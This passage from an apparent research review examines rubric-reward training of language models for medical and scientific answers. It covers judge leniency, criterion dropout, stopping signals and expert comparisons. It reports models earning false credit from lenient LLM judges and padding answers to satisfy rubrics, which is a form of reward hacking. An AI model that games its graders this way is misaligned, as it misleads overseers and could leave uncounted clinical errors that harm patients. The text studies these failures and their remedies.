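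Most of the false credit remained when half the criteria were hidden during training. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria for the model trained on full rubrics, while Claude accepted 48.7%. For the model trained with half the criteria hidden, the figures were 87.1% and 52.3%. Hiding 60% made the later medical scores slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

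Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once. If each of two near-duplicate criteria has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. A version called Block Dropout hides similar criteria together. Yang and colleagues report that this raised later scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the field and model size.

The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the tables, because nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half its criteria hidden. One run averaged 26.2%, three points above the model trained on full rubrics (23.2%), but a second averaged 23.1%. Block Dropout's 2.8-point advantage is over this weaker run. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout. The 7-point gain in science is larger than this variation, but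 nobody has repeated it.

In medicine, stopping training at the right time might work nearly as well as dropout, since the best scores with and without dropout were almost equal. But the training judge's scores keep rising, so they can't be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four main runs.

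Neither remedy helps with errors the rubric doesn't cover. Dropout can't add a missing criterion, and the stopping signal only measures how closely the model follows the existing criteria.

Better rubric criteria could help. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that training on physician-edited rubrics gave higher benchmark scores than training on the unedited drafts. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues built rubrics from hospital records. The model that wrote the rubrics had access to what the care team did next, while the model in training had only the earlier part of the record. A criterion can therefore state the dose change the team made, although that may not have been the only good choice.

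The resulting model scored 84.9% on new cases, up from 75.3% for the original model. Part of the gain came from merging the trained model with the original, and the evaluation used the same grading method as the training. Its answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. Nagar and colleagues think the reward pushed the model to list clinical steps exhaustively, so specific criteria still left an incentive to write more.

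### Experts who compared models before and after training

The main weakness of this evidence is that language models usually judge whether training has improved or worsened the answers. If these judges miss the same errors as the training judge, those errors go uncounted. In the planted-error tests by Farrow and colleagues, three different judges performed close to chance at detecting wrong thresholds. Rubric training could make such errors more common without visibly changing a panel's scores.

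Experts have checked the grading more often than the trained model. In *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), doctors labeled 200 criterion verdicts and agreed more with GPT-4.1, the judge used for evaluation, than with the small judge used in training. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts found the new method's criteria more clinically relevant than those from a simpler method, but the model trained on the new criteria was tested only on benchmarks. The paper warns that neither result shows that the model is safe for patients.

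The most direct comparison by doctors is in *ResidencyRL* (2026), in which Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations. The training rewarded six qualities, including diagnostic accuracy and communication, and penalized safety failures. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained model with the original on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases. They judged that it gathered information more completely in 90.7% and that its management plan was more appropriate in 75.3%.

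This is good evidence that rubric training can produce consultations that doctors prefer. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the judges who had no rubric reached a contrasting verdict, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Liévin and colleagues used a stronger model, trained it on whole conversations and penalized safety failures directly.

A preference still does not measure how many errors a model makes. The trained model's largest reported advantage was in completeness, which was also the only quality that improved in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

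Machine-learning experts made a similar comparison in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They preferred the trained model's research plans in 70% of their judgments and found that the plans satisfied 79.8% of the rubric items, up from 73.8%. The experts applied the rubric themselves, so a lenient LLM judge can't explain the gain. They could still have missed flaws that no rubric item covered, and some flaws in a research plan may appear only when someone tries to carry it out.
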